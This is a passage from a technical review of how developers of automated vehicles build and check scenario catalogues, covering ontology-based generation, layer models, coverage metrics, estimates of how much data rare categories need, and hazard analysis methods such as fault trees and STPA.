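By 2017 the Braunschweig group had concluded that its database would not scale to vehicles with a wider range of uses. The team had needed so many exceptions because a database stores the words "lorry", "hard shoulder" and "80 km/h" but not their meanings. An ontology also stores their meanings. Bagschik and colleagues used the road-building guidelines and a description of what the vehicle is for, and relied on experts to say how the guidelines depend on one another. For instance, separate speed limits for each lane require at least three lanes in each direction.

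An ontology has two parts. One holds concepts and the rules that connect them, such as "a car is a vehicle" and "a motorway lane can have a neighbouring lane". The other holds instances, the particular things in one scene, such as a blue car in the right-hand lane of a certain road. In most earlier work on automated driving, sensors supplied the instances and software used them to infer, for example, that the car ahead must slow down. The Braunschweig group's software instead starts with the concepts and derives every set of instances that the rules permit.

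The concepts belong to five layers:

1. the road itself, with its geometry and the way its parts connect
2. traffic infrastructure, such as signs and barriers, and the traffic rules it expresses
3. temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks, which in this model last no longer than a day
4. movable and stationary objects, including road users and their manoeuvres
5. the weather and its effects on the other layers

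In the paper's example, the software generates a scene with two cars on a two-lane motorway. It starts with a road layout from the guidelines, here two lanes and a hard shoulder, and adds optional elements such as crash barriers. This gives only a list of what the scene contains, so the software then works out how the elements are arranged, for example that the hard shoulder is to the right of the right-hand lane.

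Each lane has a fixed number of positions, in this case two, and the software places the cars on them in every possible way. Rules then determine what each car could do from its position. It can follow another vehicle, approach it or fall back from it, start from a standstill, or change lanes. A car can move left only if there is a lane on that side with no car beside or ahead of it. In the finished scene, a yellow car follows the right-hand lane, and a blue car behind it starts to pull out. Finally, the software repeats each scene for every type of weather in the ontology.

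As it generates combinations, the software removes duplicate scenes, such as those that differ only because two cars have swapped places. Swapping a car and a lorry does create a new scene. The software also removes manoeuvres that traffic rules forbid, such as a lorry overtaking where a sign prohibits it, and combinations that the developers consider invalid. For example, a catalogue of normal driving excludes two cars changing lanes towards the same position, but the developers can include this combination when they want critical scenes.

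Whoever writes the elimination rules has to decide whether "impossible" means physically impossible or only something a sensible driver would not do. This choice matters greatly for safety, because drivers do overtake where it is forbidden and pull out into cars in their blind spot. The lane-change rule never produces the second case, because it requires the space beside the car to be empty.

### What 284 concepts produce

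The 2017 ontology contained 284 classes of concepts, 762 logical axioms and 75 rules. For a first test, Bagschik and colleagues generated scenes with three vehicles on a single three-lane layout, with three positions per lane and good weather. They obtained 1,016 scenes, and would have had more than three times as many if they had not removed duplicates.

The number of scenes grows quickly because the choices multiply. Three vehicles of the same class can occupy nine positions in 84 ways, so each placement has on average about 12 combinations of manoeuvres, or 2.3 manoeuvres per vehicle. With a fourth vehicle, there are 126 placements and, at 2.3 manoeuvres per vehicle, about 28 combinations for each. That makes about 3,500 scenes, or slightly fewer if the fuller road leaves less room to change lanes. If there are only three vehicles but each can be a car or a lorry, there are about 8,100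 scenes, eight times as many as for three vehicles of the same class.

The group also generated 652 road layouts with two, three or four lanes and different traffic rules, but did not put vehicles on them. If each layout had 1,016 scenes, there would be 662,432 scenes in total. This figure only illustrates the growth, since a two-lane road has room for fewer combinations and a four-lane road for more. It also covers only three similar vehicles in good weather.

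Nobody can review all 662,432 scenes, which would take about 55,000 hours at five minutes each. At the same pace, an expert could check the ontology's 1,121 classes, axioms and rules in about 93 hours. Bagschik and colleagues regard it as the main advantage that engineers review the knowledge instead of the scenes, because elements that are correct in the ontology will also be correct in every combination.

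If a reviewer notices that lorries are missing, someone can add one concept, and the software will put lorries into every scene where the rules allow them. In an expert-written list, someone would have to go through all the entries and decide where a lorry makes a difference.

Reviewing only the knowledge is risky because 75 rules can interact in ways that are hard to see by reading them. A rule that is too loose produces absurd scenes, such as two cars in the same place, which anyone who looks at the output will notice. Rules that are too strict are harder to catch because they delete real scenes, and nothing in the output shows what is missing. Kemmann's example statement that a highway excludes parking is reasonable as traffic law, but a generator that used it as a rule could remove every car broken down on a highway from the catalogue.

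### What nobody modelled

The software can combine only what someone has put into the ontology, and Bagschik and colleagues list several omissions in theirs. They had not yet implemented the third layer, so there were no temporary roadworks. Vehicles could be placed only in driving lanes, so none could stand on the hard shoulder. Two motorcycles could not appear beside a lorry. The ontology also lacked real roads that depart from the guidelines, which they say only real-world data can reveal.

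None of these is unusual. The group had just spent years on a vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, yet its new ontology could not generate a scene with that vehicle at work. The researchers knew about roadworks and hard shoulders but left them for later because this was a first evaluation. However, a manufacturer that takes over an unfinished ontology would get hundreds of thousands of scenes and could easily mistake the quantity for completeness.

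Such gaps are easier to find in an ontology than in a long list of scenes, because a reviewer can check whether the object classes include animals. But the reviewer still has to think of animals, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that many would not.

Kemmann had already raised this objection to a doctoral thesis written at Audi, which treated a set of scenarios as complete once it contained everything derivable from given factors and rules. That works only if the factors and rules are themselves complete. Kemmann thought it impossible to write rules that capture all the knowledge relevant to hazard analysis, and thought the fundamental difficulty was deciding which factors matter. In the Braunschweig group, Menzel and colleagues state in a footnote that they think nobody can generate a complete set of requirements for higher levels of automation, and Bagschik and colleagues recommend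 using the generator alongside recorded traffic.

### Four, five and six layers

Layers help reviewers because they divide the search for gaps into smaller questions, such as "what else could stand beside the road?" They work best if everyone puts the same things in the same layer. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, found that people put the same things in different layers. The paper traces the model from the four layers in Schuldt's doctoral thesis, through the Braunschweig group's five, to a version with a sixth layer for digital information. As the model developed, items moved between layers and layers changed names.

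| Item | Schuldt's four layers | Five layers | Six layers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lane markings | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| traffic signs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| roadworks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| vehicles | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| weather | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| messages between vehicles | – | – | 6 |

The 2017 ontology paper inconsistently assigns markings to the first layer in its description and to the second in its example. If two companies followed different versions and compared their catalogues layer by layer, each would find markings apparently missing from one of the other's layers, and they might overlook something that really is missing.

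Scholtes and colleagues extended the model from motorways to cities and tried to settle which layer each item belongs to with definitions and eight guidelines. Some of their decisions are subtle. A tree beside the road belongs to layer 2, a falling tree to layer 4, and a tree lying across the road to layer 3. A traffic light belongs to layer 1, but its current color belongs to layer 6. They say their table of items gives examples and is incomplete.

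The six-layer model is also independent of any particular vehicle by design. It describes what is physically there, without anyone's goals or expected behaviour, and machine perception is left to future work. Layer 4 includes trailers, for example, but the model does not record that a certain camera fails to detect low, empty ones. Different companies can therefore use the same description, but they cannot tell from the six layers alone which details will cause problems for a particular vehicle.

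The six layers are headings that someone has to fill in. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* did this for city traffic by building an ontology on the layers that defines the items, their properties and their relations in machine-readable form.

### The same method in 2025 and 2026

The six layers have since become a common way to describe driving scenes, including to language models. *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding* (2025) uses them to organise tests of how well models that process text and images understand traffic. *From Words to Collisions* (2025) uses them to turn simulator files into text from which a language model can evaluate scenarios and create dangerous ones. It leaves out temporary changes and environmental conditions, which is sensible because its simulations do not need them.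 However, a model that receives no description of roadworks or rain is unlikely to account for them.

The layer definitions have also changed again. *From Words to Collisions* puts traffic signs in the second layer, although Scholtes and colleagues had moved permanent signs to the first.

Recent generators still rely on people for the categories. The SAT-based generator in *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* lists every scenario that its model allows, but people refine that model through trial and error and manual review.

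*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) starts one step later, with the categories already in place. In one example, a cyclist crosses the street from behind three parked cars as an automated vehicle approaches with another car behind it. Constraints fix the length of the road at 150 m and the automated vehicle's initial speed at 50 km/h, and limit how much faster or slower the second car may be. A solver searches for movements that satisfy all the constraints. Once it finds a solution, the software can add a constraint that excludes it and run the solver again to look for another.

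The solver could keep returning movements that are almost identical, so Putze's team studies how to measure the variety in a set of generated scenarios. The team calculates the distance between the movements in each pair of scenarios and combines the distances into one score. A high score means that the scenarios within a category differ from one another, but it does not indicate whether a category is missing. The team assumes that developers already have a set of categories that covers the ODD. Within each category, only the road users' movements vary, while the road, roadside structures and weather stay fixed.

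Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, vary all six layers. The authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops automated driving systems. They list 21 things an automated vehicle must be able to do, such as changing lanes, turning left across traffic and docking at a loading bay. They then combine each with values from the six layers:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, with ω in Ω₁ × … × Ω₆

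Here b is one of the 21 behaviours, each Ω is the set of possible values for one layer, and ω is one choice from every layer. In the paper's example, a vehicle changes lanes on a three-lane highway at night in the rain while another car cuts into the target lane 1.5 seconds from a collision. Even three values per layer would give 3⁶ × 21, or 15,309, families of scenarios. Each comes with pass/fail criteria, which the Braunschweig scenes did not have.

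Shinde and colleagues describe their list of behaviours as illustrative, not comprehensive, and say they know of no published metric for how well a set of scenarios covers the behaviours a vehicle needs. Ten years earlier, the hard-shoulder team reported that it knew of no measure of completeness. The list by Shinde and colleagues shows why such a metric would be useful. They include avoiding pedestrians among the urban behaviours but not the highway ones, because they describe highways as having only vehicles on them. Their highway scenarios also omit a pedestrian on the carriageway, whose absence was enough to make a motorway catalogue incomplete.

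## Can recorded traffic show what the experts missed?

A drone above a motorway films all the traffic below, including situations that experts in a workshop would not have suggested, so its recordings can serve as an independent check on an expert-written catalogue. But each recording is a series of positions and speeds, which developers must sort into scenarios before they can compare it with the catalogue. They can write a rule for each category, add tags for the details, or let software group similar scenarios by itself.

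### Sorting by rules

A rule turns a catalogue entry into a condition that software can check, such as "another car enters this lane and becomes the vehicle ahead". Weber, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) wrote such rules for German motorways in *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn*. To describe motorway driving as completely as possible, they built their catalogue from driving states such as following, transitions such as lane changes, and simultaneous interactions such as being passed. International experts then reviewed the catalogue in a workshop and suggested more entries, mostly special cases such as another vehicle overtaking within the recorded car's own lane.

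Finally, the team applied the rules to highD, a public dataset of drone recordings from German motorways. It covers 16 hours of traffic, in which about 110,000 vehicles drove a combined 44,500 km. The software extracted more than 600,000 scenarios. The team also found corner cases that the catalogue still did not address, and added them. Recordings can therefore reveal cases that two groups of experts missed, although a corner case isn't necessarily dangerous.

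Rules reveal such a gap only indirectly. The software finds a moment that fits no rule, or fits one badly, and a person has to work out what happened. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) analyses about 120 hours of driving each from Boston and Singapore, and classes 1,618 pieces of the Boston data and 5,457 of the Singapore data as "Unknown". Any of them could be a new kind of situation, a sensor error or ordinary driving that the rules describe too narrowly.

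A situation that nobody defined may also satisfy an existing rule, as a car towing a low trailer would have done in the inD trial. It is then not among the unmatched cases left for a person to examine.

Many teams combine several features into a grid, which makes empty cells easy to find. *AXE* (2026) sorts clips by how the vehicle speeds up or slows down (six classes), how it steers (five) and what moves around it (eight). This gives 240 cells, and the developers filled those with few clips using another dataset. The grid has no axis for weather or light, so a dataset with no night drives could still fill every cell.

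Schallau and colleagues tried a much finer grid on 113,767 segments of simulated city traffic. They observed 26% of about 5,000 possible classes. Nobody could examine the 3,702 missing classes one by one, so the team looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. It found five, including overtaking combined with a red light, and heavy traffic combined with a stop sign. An expert could easily overlook such combinations. This method finds them reliably, but only among features that someone has already defined.

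Better labelling software does not remove this limit. *SCOUT* (2025) used a vision-language model to label 80,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles. The model checked each scene against a fixed list of 68 types of conflict, so any other type would have had no label.

### Tags and four measures of coverage

Tags describe details that a category leaves open. A cut-in might carry the tags "truck" and "vehicle alongside on the left". De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, combined 18 tags with the ten categories mentioned in the fourth section, and measured how well highD covered the 180 combinations:

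coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number of scenarios the developer wants for each combination. Taking the minimum prevents a very common combination from making up for a missing one. With n = 10, highD scored 100%, because even the rarest combination, in which another vehicle moves right while the recorded vehicle changes lanes in front of someone, occurred 12 times.

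Motorcycles and roadworks have no tag, so the score would be 100% whether or not the recordings contained any.

The other three measures start from the recordings. Time-based coverage is the share of moments that fit at least one category. The figure of about 75% in the fourth section is an example. Actor-based coverage is the share of nearby road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The last measure also takes into account how long they play such a part, as a share of the time they are nearby.

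The measures based on road users are harder to satisfy with a catch-all category such as "no vehicle ahead". Actor-based coverage was 100% for vehicles less than 10 m ahead in the same lane, but fell substantially once the team included other lanes or vehicles behind. None of the ten categories has a vehicle two lanes away as a main actor, and only one includes a vehicle that may stay behind throughout. The catalogue could therefore fail to describe a car approaching fast from the rear even if every moment had a label. Actor-based coverage would reveal the omission, but someone would still have to decide whether the catalogue needs an entry for it.

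De Gelder and colleagues warn that detection errors distort the results. Coverage rises if the software detects cut-ins that never happened and falls if it misses real ones. They also point out that a road user may be missing from the recording altogether. If the recording car had the camera from the earlier example, which overlooks low, empty trailers, the trailers would never enter the data, and no measure of coverage would reflect their absence.

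### How much data does a rare category need?

One informal test is to plot the number of different categories found against the amount of data. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, which engineers call saturation. In the simulated city traffic, the classes for roads and signs were complete after 12,233 segments. But a curve can also look flat because the common categories have all been found and new rare ones appear too slowly to notice. When Schallau's team left out weather and light, 15 classes accounted for 85,120 of the 113,767 segments, and the other 160 observed classes made up the rest.

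For a single category, the amount of data needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the category makes up a share p of all scenarios and each recorded scenario is an independent draw. The chance that one scenario belongs to some other category is 1 − p, and the chance that n scenarios in a row do is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the category at least once with confidence c, this must be no more than 1 − c, and so

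n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − c) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. The first section's calculation for test driving has the same factor of three.

If each scenario lasts three seconds, the requirement looks like this:

| Share of scenarios | Category comes up about once in | Scenarios needed (95%) | Hours of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
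| 1 in 1,000 | 50 minutes | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 hours | 30,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83 hours | 300,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 830 hours | 3,000,000 | 2,500 |

A large company could collect this much data. But the categories are less rare than they sound. Someone who drives an hour a day would meet a situation with a share of 1 in 100,000 about every twelve weeks.

### All the categories at once

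A complete catalogue needs every category, and seeing all of them takes longer than seeing any particular one. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. With a fair die, it takes 14.7 rolls on average to see all six faces. The first two faces take just over two of those rolls, and the last takes six.

If the categories have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of having seen all of them after n scenarios is approximately

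(1 − e^(−p₁n)) × (1 − e^(−p₂n)) × …

It takes 30,000 recorded scenarios to be 95% confident of seeing a category at least once if it makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Seeing all of ten such categories with the same confidence takes about 53,000, and all of a hundred about 76,000. The amount of recording needed therefore depends on the number of rare categories, but much more on how rare they are.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned this into a rule for when to stop collecting data. A developer counts how often each known category occurs, then adds one hypothetical unseen category, chooses a share for it, and scales the others down so the total stays at 100%. A computer draws scenarios at random until every category has come up, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. The developer takes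 the number of draws that was enough in 95% or 99% of the runs. If the real dataset is larger than that and no new category has turned up, the developer can stop.

In one example, a team has collected 50,000 motorway scenarios and knows 45 categories. For a hypothetical category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, 99% confidence requires 46,561 scenarios, so the team can stop collecting. For a category that makes up 1 in 100,000, it requires 512,982, so the team has about a tenth of what it needs.

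The group tested four sets of frequencies, three invented and one based on American driving data. When the hypothetical category was much rarer than all the known ones, the number of known categories hardly mattered. With its share at 1 in 1,000, the requirement was 2,991 scenarios for 15 known categories and 3,001 for 45, both close to the 3,000 from the simple formula. In the fourth set, half of the 30 known categories had shares between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000. The simulated collector had to wait for those as well, which raised the requirement to 46,007 scenarios.

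In the motorway example, if one further category with a share of 1 in 10,000 or more existed, there was a 99% chance that the team would have seen it by now. Hauer and colleagues instead give a 99% probability that no such category exists. That claim is slightly stronger than their calculation supports, because the probability also depends on how plausible such a category was beforehand.

The unseen part of traffic may also consist of many categories instead of one. For example, 1,000 unlisted categories, each with a share of 1 in 100,000, would together make up 1% of all scenarios. After 50,000 recorded scenarios, about 390 of these categories would have appeared. The remaining 610 or so would still account for about 0.6% of traffic, so a vehicle would meet one of them roughly every eight minutes.

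A careful team would notice this, because new categories would keep appearing. It could estimate the share of traffic that belongs to unseen categories using a rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of scenarios. In this example, about 300 categories would have appeared once, and 300 divided by 50,000 gives roughly 0.6%, which matches the true share.

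Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from those they have caught, and the capture-recapture method in the fourth section is related. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, described missing classes of scenario as an "unseen species problem" and left it for later work. Celin, in a thesis at the University of Padua, then used statistical methods from biology to estimate how many classes an automated vehicle might meet. But while an ecologist can see that a beetle is new, software that sorts traffic by a fixed list of rules cannot count a new category the first time it appears.

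### Letting software form the categories

Roßberg and colleagues avoided a fixed list in the study described in the third section. Their three-second scenarios come from highD. Each contains the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight vehicles around it, for a total of up to 2,700 numbers.

The first part of their neural network, the encoder, compresses these numbers to 64. The software compares the result with a list of stored patterns, called a codebook, and assigns the scenario to the nearest pattern. The decoder then reconstructs the vehicles' movements from that pattern alone. Training adjusts the encoder, the patterns and the decoder until the reconstructed movements are close to the real ones. Each pattern then serves as a category that nobody had to define in advance. A small additional classifier predicts whether the vehicle will keep its lane, move left or move right,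 which helps the network separate scenarios that end differently.

Networks of this type tend to leave some of the patterns in their codebook unused. An earlier one used only 49 of its 60 patterns. Roßberg's version moves neglected patterns towards scenarios in the data, and it used all 64 patterns in one trial, all 128 in a second and 253 of 256 in a third.

The group then applied Hauer's method to the three sets of categories, at 95% confidence. The third section gave the results for a hypothetical category of 1 in 1,000, but the rarer ones change the picture:

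| Share of the hypothetical category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

In the top row, going from 64 to 128 categories multiplies the data needed by almost eight. In the bottom row, the number of categories makes little difference, and all three figures are close to the simple formula's 300,000, which is about 21 times as many scenarios as the group had.

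Roßberg's group says the top row contradicts Hauer's finding that the number of categories does not matter, but the two results are consistent because Hauer's fourth set of frequencies had already behaved the same way. When some known categories are rarer than the hypothetical one, they determine the answer. Roßberg's group recommends choosing a hypothetical category that is rarer than all the known ones, a condition the top row does not meet for 128 or 253 categories. A developer who follows this advice gains much less by keeping the number of categories low.

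Finer categories also make it harder to estimate how often rare situations occur. A requirement of 30,000 scenarios implies that the rarest known category has a share of around 1 in 10,000. The group trained the network on 9,841 scenarios, so the rarest categories probably contained only one or two. One example is too few for a reliable estimate. The situation might arise once in 3,000 scenarios or once in 50,000, and the data requirement would change accordingly.

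Finer categories are more uniform. The researchers checked whether the scenarios in each category ended in the same manoeuvre, using a score that runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1.585 for an even mixture of three manoeuvres. On scenarios the network had not seen in training, the average score fell from 0.56 with 64 categories to 0.35 with 253, and the error in reconstructing the movements fell from 4.40 to 2.70. On the training scenarios, the reconstruction error was only 0.23. The categories describe the recordings they came from far better than new ones, which is a poor sign for a method meant to support conclusions about unrecorded traffic.

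The frequencies also differ from those on a real motorway, because the group selected scenarios so that lane-keeping, moves to the left and moves to the right were about equally common. In ordinary traffic most vehicles keep their lane most of the time, so a category of lane changes that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the selected scenarios would be much rarer on the road.

Learned categories can reveal a kind of movement that no expert listed, but the software does not flag it as new. It assigns every scenario to the nearest pattern, however far away that is, so it would group a wrong-way driver with whatever traffic looked most similar. A team could set a limit on the distance, or inspect the scenarios that the decoder rebuilds badly. It would then have leftover scenarios to examine, much as it would with rules.

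### Comparing scenes as networks of vehicles

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each scene as a graph. Every road user is a point, and lines between the points show who is ahead of whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. A graph can hold any number of vehicles, whereas Roßberg's scenarios have at most nine.

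The two researchers first drew 18 typical patterns by hand, such as one vehicle following another with a third alongside, and used software to search for them in larger scenes. They used 17,000 scenes from Argoverse, a dataset recorded in six American cities, and 2,050 from CARLA, a driving simulator. Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the road users.

Some traffic patterns were much rarer in the simulations than on real roads. A vehicle left the lane ahead of another at an intersection in 8.2% of real scenes and 0.3% of simulated ones. Oncoming traffic at an intersection appeared in 9.1% of real scenes and 2.6% of simulated ones. Plain following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% of scenes compared with 31.8% in real traffic. A developer who tested only in these simulations would rarely see a vehicle leave the lane ahead at an intersection, and could not tell this from the number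 of simulated hours.

Because experts still had to write the list of hand-drawn patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. A region with many real scenes and no simulated ones would be a gap, even if no one had a name for it. They plotted the two datasets this way and checked examples of neighbouring scenes, but they did not list any gaps that the network revealed and the 18 patterns did not cover.

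The designers also decide what the network treats as similar. During training, they made two altered copies of each graph, slightly changing speeds and distances and removing about a tenth of the lines, and trained the network to treat the copies as alike. This keeps it from responding to trivial differences, but it could also make it ignore an important one, because a removed line may be the one between a car and the vehicle about to hit it.

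The method uses Argoverse as the standard, so it can find what the simulator lacks relative to the recordings, but not what the recordings themselves lack.

### Are the scenarios independent, and does traffic stay the same?

The formulas assume that scenarios are independent, but scenarios from real recordings come in related groups. Schallau's team got 1,104 hours of driving data from just over eight hours of simulation by treating each vehicle in turn as the automated one. De Gelder's group did the same with the vehicles in highD. This is a sensible way to find more combinations, but it turns a single lane change into three scenarios: a cut-in for the car now behind it, a departure for the car that had been following it, and a lane change for the car that made it.

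Scenarios recorded in the same weather or at the same place are also correlated. Suppose one drive in 200 is foggy, and a situation occurs only in fog, where it makes up one scenario in 50. Its overall share is 1 in 10,000, so 30,000 independent scenarios would have a 5% chance of missing it. If the team collects those scenarios as 300 drives of 100 each, the chance rises to about 27%. highD has more than 100,000 vehicles but only six recording locations, so for any situation that depends on road layout, the effective sample size is closer to six.

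More data from the same source will not correct this. Hauer's group points out that recording traffic in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. *What Did I Learn?* shows a similar difference between Singapore and Boston. From about the same number of hours, Singapore provided a wider range of contexts, while Boston had more situations in which the vehicle approached a crossing. A developer who had recorded in one city until nothing new appeared would still have had more to find in the other.

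No matter how much traffic a team records, it will not capture situations that do not exist yet, such as a habit that drivers will pick up only once they share the road with robotaxis.

### Rare and dangerous

The calculation treats harmless and deadly categories alike. Suppose a situation makes up 1 in 10 million scenarios, so that a vehicle meets it once in about 8,300 hours of driving, and the vehicle handles it so badly that one encounter in ten is fatal. At 100 km/h, this situation alone would cause a death every 8.3 million km. The first section used 500 million km as a round figure for the distance between fatal accidents, so one missing entry would make them happen about 60 times as often. To have a 95% chance of seeing the situation at least once, a developer would need 30 million independent scenarios, or 25,000 hours of recording.

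Some real cases are even rarer. Cruise estimated that a collision like the San Francisco crash happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a 95% chance of recording one would take 30 million to 300 million miles. highD contains about 28,000 miles. Recording has an advantage over test driving because ordinary cars can do it before the automated vehicle exists, and the recorded miles still count after a software update. Developers and regulators decide how much remaining unseen risk is acceptable when they set safety targets.

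Dangerous cases are also scarce within known categories. In 2019 de Gelder's group studied about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving, leaving out full stops. They described each event by its average deceleration, drop in speed and final speed, then estimated how far the sample's distribution of these values was likely to be from the true one. For a moderate error limit of 0.003, they would have needed about 28,000 events. Assuming that deceleration was unrelated to the two speed values reduced this to about 800.

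They suggest a limit of around 0.001 for analysing edge cases. If their fitted curves continue that far, reaching it would take roughly 10 million events without the assumption and about 50,000 with it. This extrapolates far beyond the 2,800 events behind the curves, but it shows how much can depend on an assumption that looks harmless in everyday driving. That assumption may well fail in an emergency, when people brake as hard as they can.

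*From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) creates synthetic critical scenarios from recorded motorway driving to reach "unknown unsafe" ones. Changing the recorded values can produce a tighter cut-in than any in the data, but it cannot add a kind of situation that the data lack, as with the parameter ranges in the first section.

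## Can structured hazard analysis, simulation search or language models find the rest?

Recordings contain only situations that somebody has already driven through. To find others, developers can reason backwards from an accident to its possible causes, let a simulator search for conditions in which the vehicle crashes, or ask a language model for suggestions.

### Working back from an accident

Structured hazard analysis starts with an outcome the vehicle must avoid, such as hitting the car ahead, and works backward to its possible causes. If nothing in the vehicle has broken, a crash usually requires both a triggering condition, such as glare that blinds a camera, and a situation that leaves little room for error, such as a short following distance. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes that a moment of glare often does no harm, because software that tracks objects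 over time can compensate for a brief lapse in detection.

*Systematic Approach towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025) compares several procedures of this kind. One, by Kramer and colleagues, comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles. They applied it to a "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on German motorways at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes and brakes in emergencies. The system does not have to handle roadworks, slip roads or extreme weather.

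The analysts first pair basic scenarios with basic manoeuvres and apply guide words to each pair. For example, "approach" and "too late" describe a vehicle that brakes too late behind a slower car. They note what a bystander would see, which accident could follow, and what other conditions the accident would require.

The analysts then start again from inside the system. They apply the guide words to the inputs, calculations and outputs of each part of the software, such as object detection, and trace how each error would affect the vehicle's behaviour. They add any behaviour missing from the first list, and use each list to check the other. They also record what in the surroundings could trigger the error and whether a human driver would struggle in the same conditions. A crash barrier that reflects radar waves can confuse a sensor but not a driver, so accident records from ordinary cars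 are unlikely to include it.

Finally, they look for combinations by drawing a fault tree with the accident at the top and adding the environmental conditions that would let an error pass from one level to the next. In one scenario the team found this way, the vehicle drives in fog and enters a tunnel, and a much slower car turns into its path from the left. The fog impairs the laser scanner, the poor light impairs the cameras, and the other car comes from outside the front radar's field of view.

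Experts could easily list fog, tunnels and cut-ins separately without thinking of them together. The fault tree leads to the combination because the vehicle has several kinds of sensor, and the accident requires a reason for each to fail. Software that combines every road with every kind of weather might produce the same scene, but it would be one among hundreds of thousands, and nothing would mark it as dangerous.

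The procedure still depends on lists that people wrote. The PEGASUS researchers chose the basic scenarios to suit the ODD. They also added guide words such as "outdated" and "misapprehended" while applying the method, and whoever applies it next may need others.

### What a forgotten condition does to the estimate

The researchers also estimate how often a hazard will occur. For one combination of conditions, they set an upper limit on its probability:

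P ≤ (μ₁ × e₁) × (μ₂ × e₂) × …

Here e₁ is the probability of meeting the first condition in an hour of driving, and μ₁ is the probability that the resulting error gets through. Adding the limits for all the combinations gives a limit for the whole hazard.

In an example with invented figures, a vehicle meets fog in one hour out of 100, a dark tunnel in one out of 10, and a slow car from outside the radar's view in one out of 100. The laser scanner fails in a tenth of the foggy cases and the cameras in a tenth of the tunnels. Nobody knows the radar's error rate, so the analysts cautiously assume it always fails and enter 1. Multiplying these figures gives a limit of one in 10 million per hour, which falls into the rarest of the researchers' four suggested classes.

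If the analysts overlooked a different condition that defeats all the sensors at once and arises once in 10,000 hours, the hazard is about 1,000 times as frequent as they calculated and belongs two classes higher. They can allow for an unknown error rate by assuming it is 1, but they leave out a condition they don't know about, as if it never occurred. The limit is valid only if the listed combinations cover every way the hazard can arise, so it can't be used as evidence that the list is complete.

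The researchers wrote that a full assessment of how well the method finds hazards would have to come later, for instance from hazard rates in real traffic.

### Four ways for a command to go wrong

Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) look for hazards by examining the system's commands. They draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, came when it wasn't needed, came at the wrong time, ended too soon or lasted too long.

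Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined STPA with HARA. They studied a function that steers or drifts around an obstacle when braking is not enough. In their main example, a truck blocks the road at a T-junction. The questions produced four kinds of unsafe command:

- The vehicle does not swerve and hits the truck.
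- It swerves when there is no hazard, and loses control or is struck from behind.
- It swerves too late, perhaps into oncoming traffic.
- It stops swerving before it has cleared the truck, or continues into an unsafe position.

It is hard to think of a failure of this command that falls outside the four categories. But the truck and the T-junction were already in the scenario before the analysis began. Arab and his co-authors report 100% coverage of hazards and unsafe commands "by construction", compared with at most 75% for HARA alone and 19% for STPA alone. These percentages cover only the hazards and commands they had identified, so a situation missing from their list would not lower the score.

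Zhu finds the same weakness in STPA generally. A necessary braking command might not come in countless situations, and the method has no structured way to get from the unsafe command to those situations. Experts have to brainstorm some of them, and the ones they think of may be similar. STPA therefore identifies systematically what the vehicle might do wrong, but experts still have to find the driving situations through the process that Bagschik's group called creative.

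### Ten street scenes from Hamburg

Zhu, who wrote the thesis in collaboration with Volkswagen, proposes a more structured search that begins with a real driving scene. The analysts divide the scene into phases, list what is in it and work out which manoeuvres would be dangerous. For each of these manoeuvres, they fill in a table whose rows are the elements of the scene, such as the lane or a cyclist, and whose columns are the stages of automated driving, from sensing to action. For each cell, experts ask whether that element could make that stage fail and cause the manoeuvre.

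In one scene, the vehicle passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the road, and the dangerous manoeuvre is an unnecessary stop. The table helped identify several possible causes of the stop. A slope could produce radar reflections that look like an obstacle. If the cyclist was touching a bicycle rack, the software might fail to separate the two and mistake them for a vehicle crossing the lane. It might also misread a hand gesture as a sign that the cyclist was about to move back into the lane.

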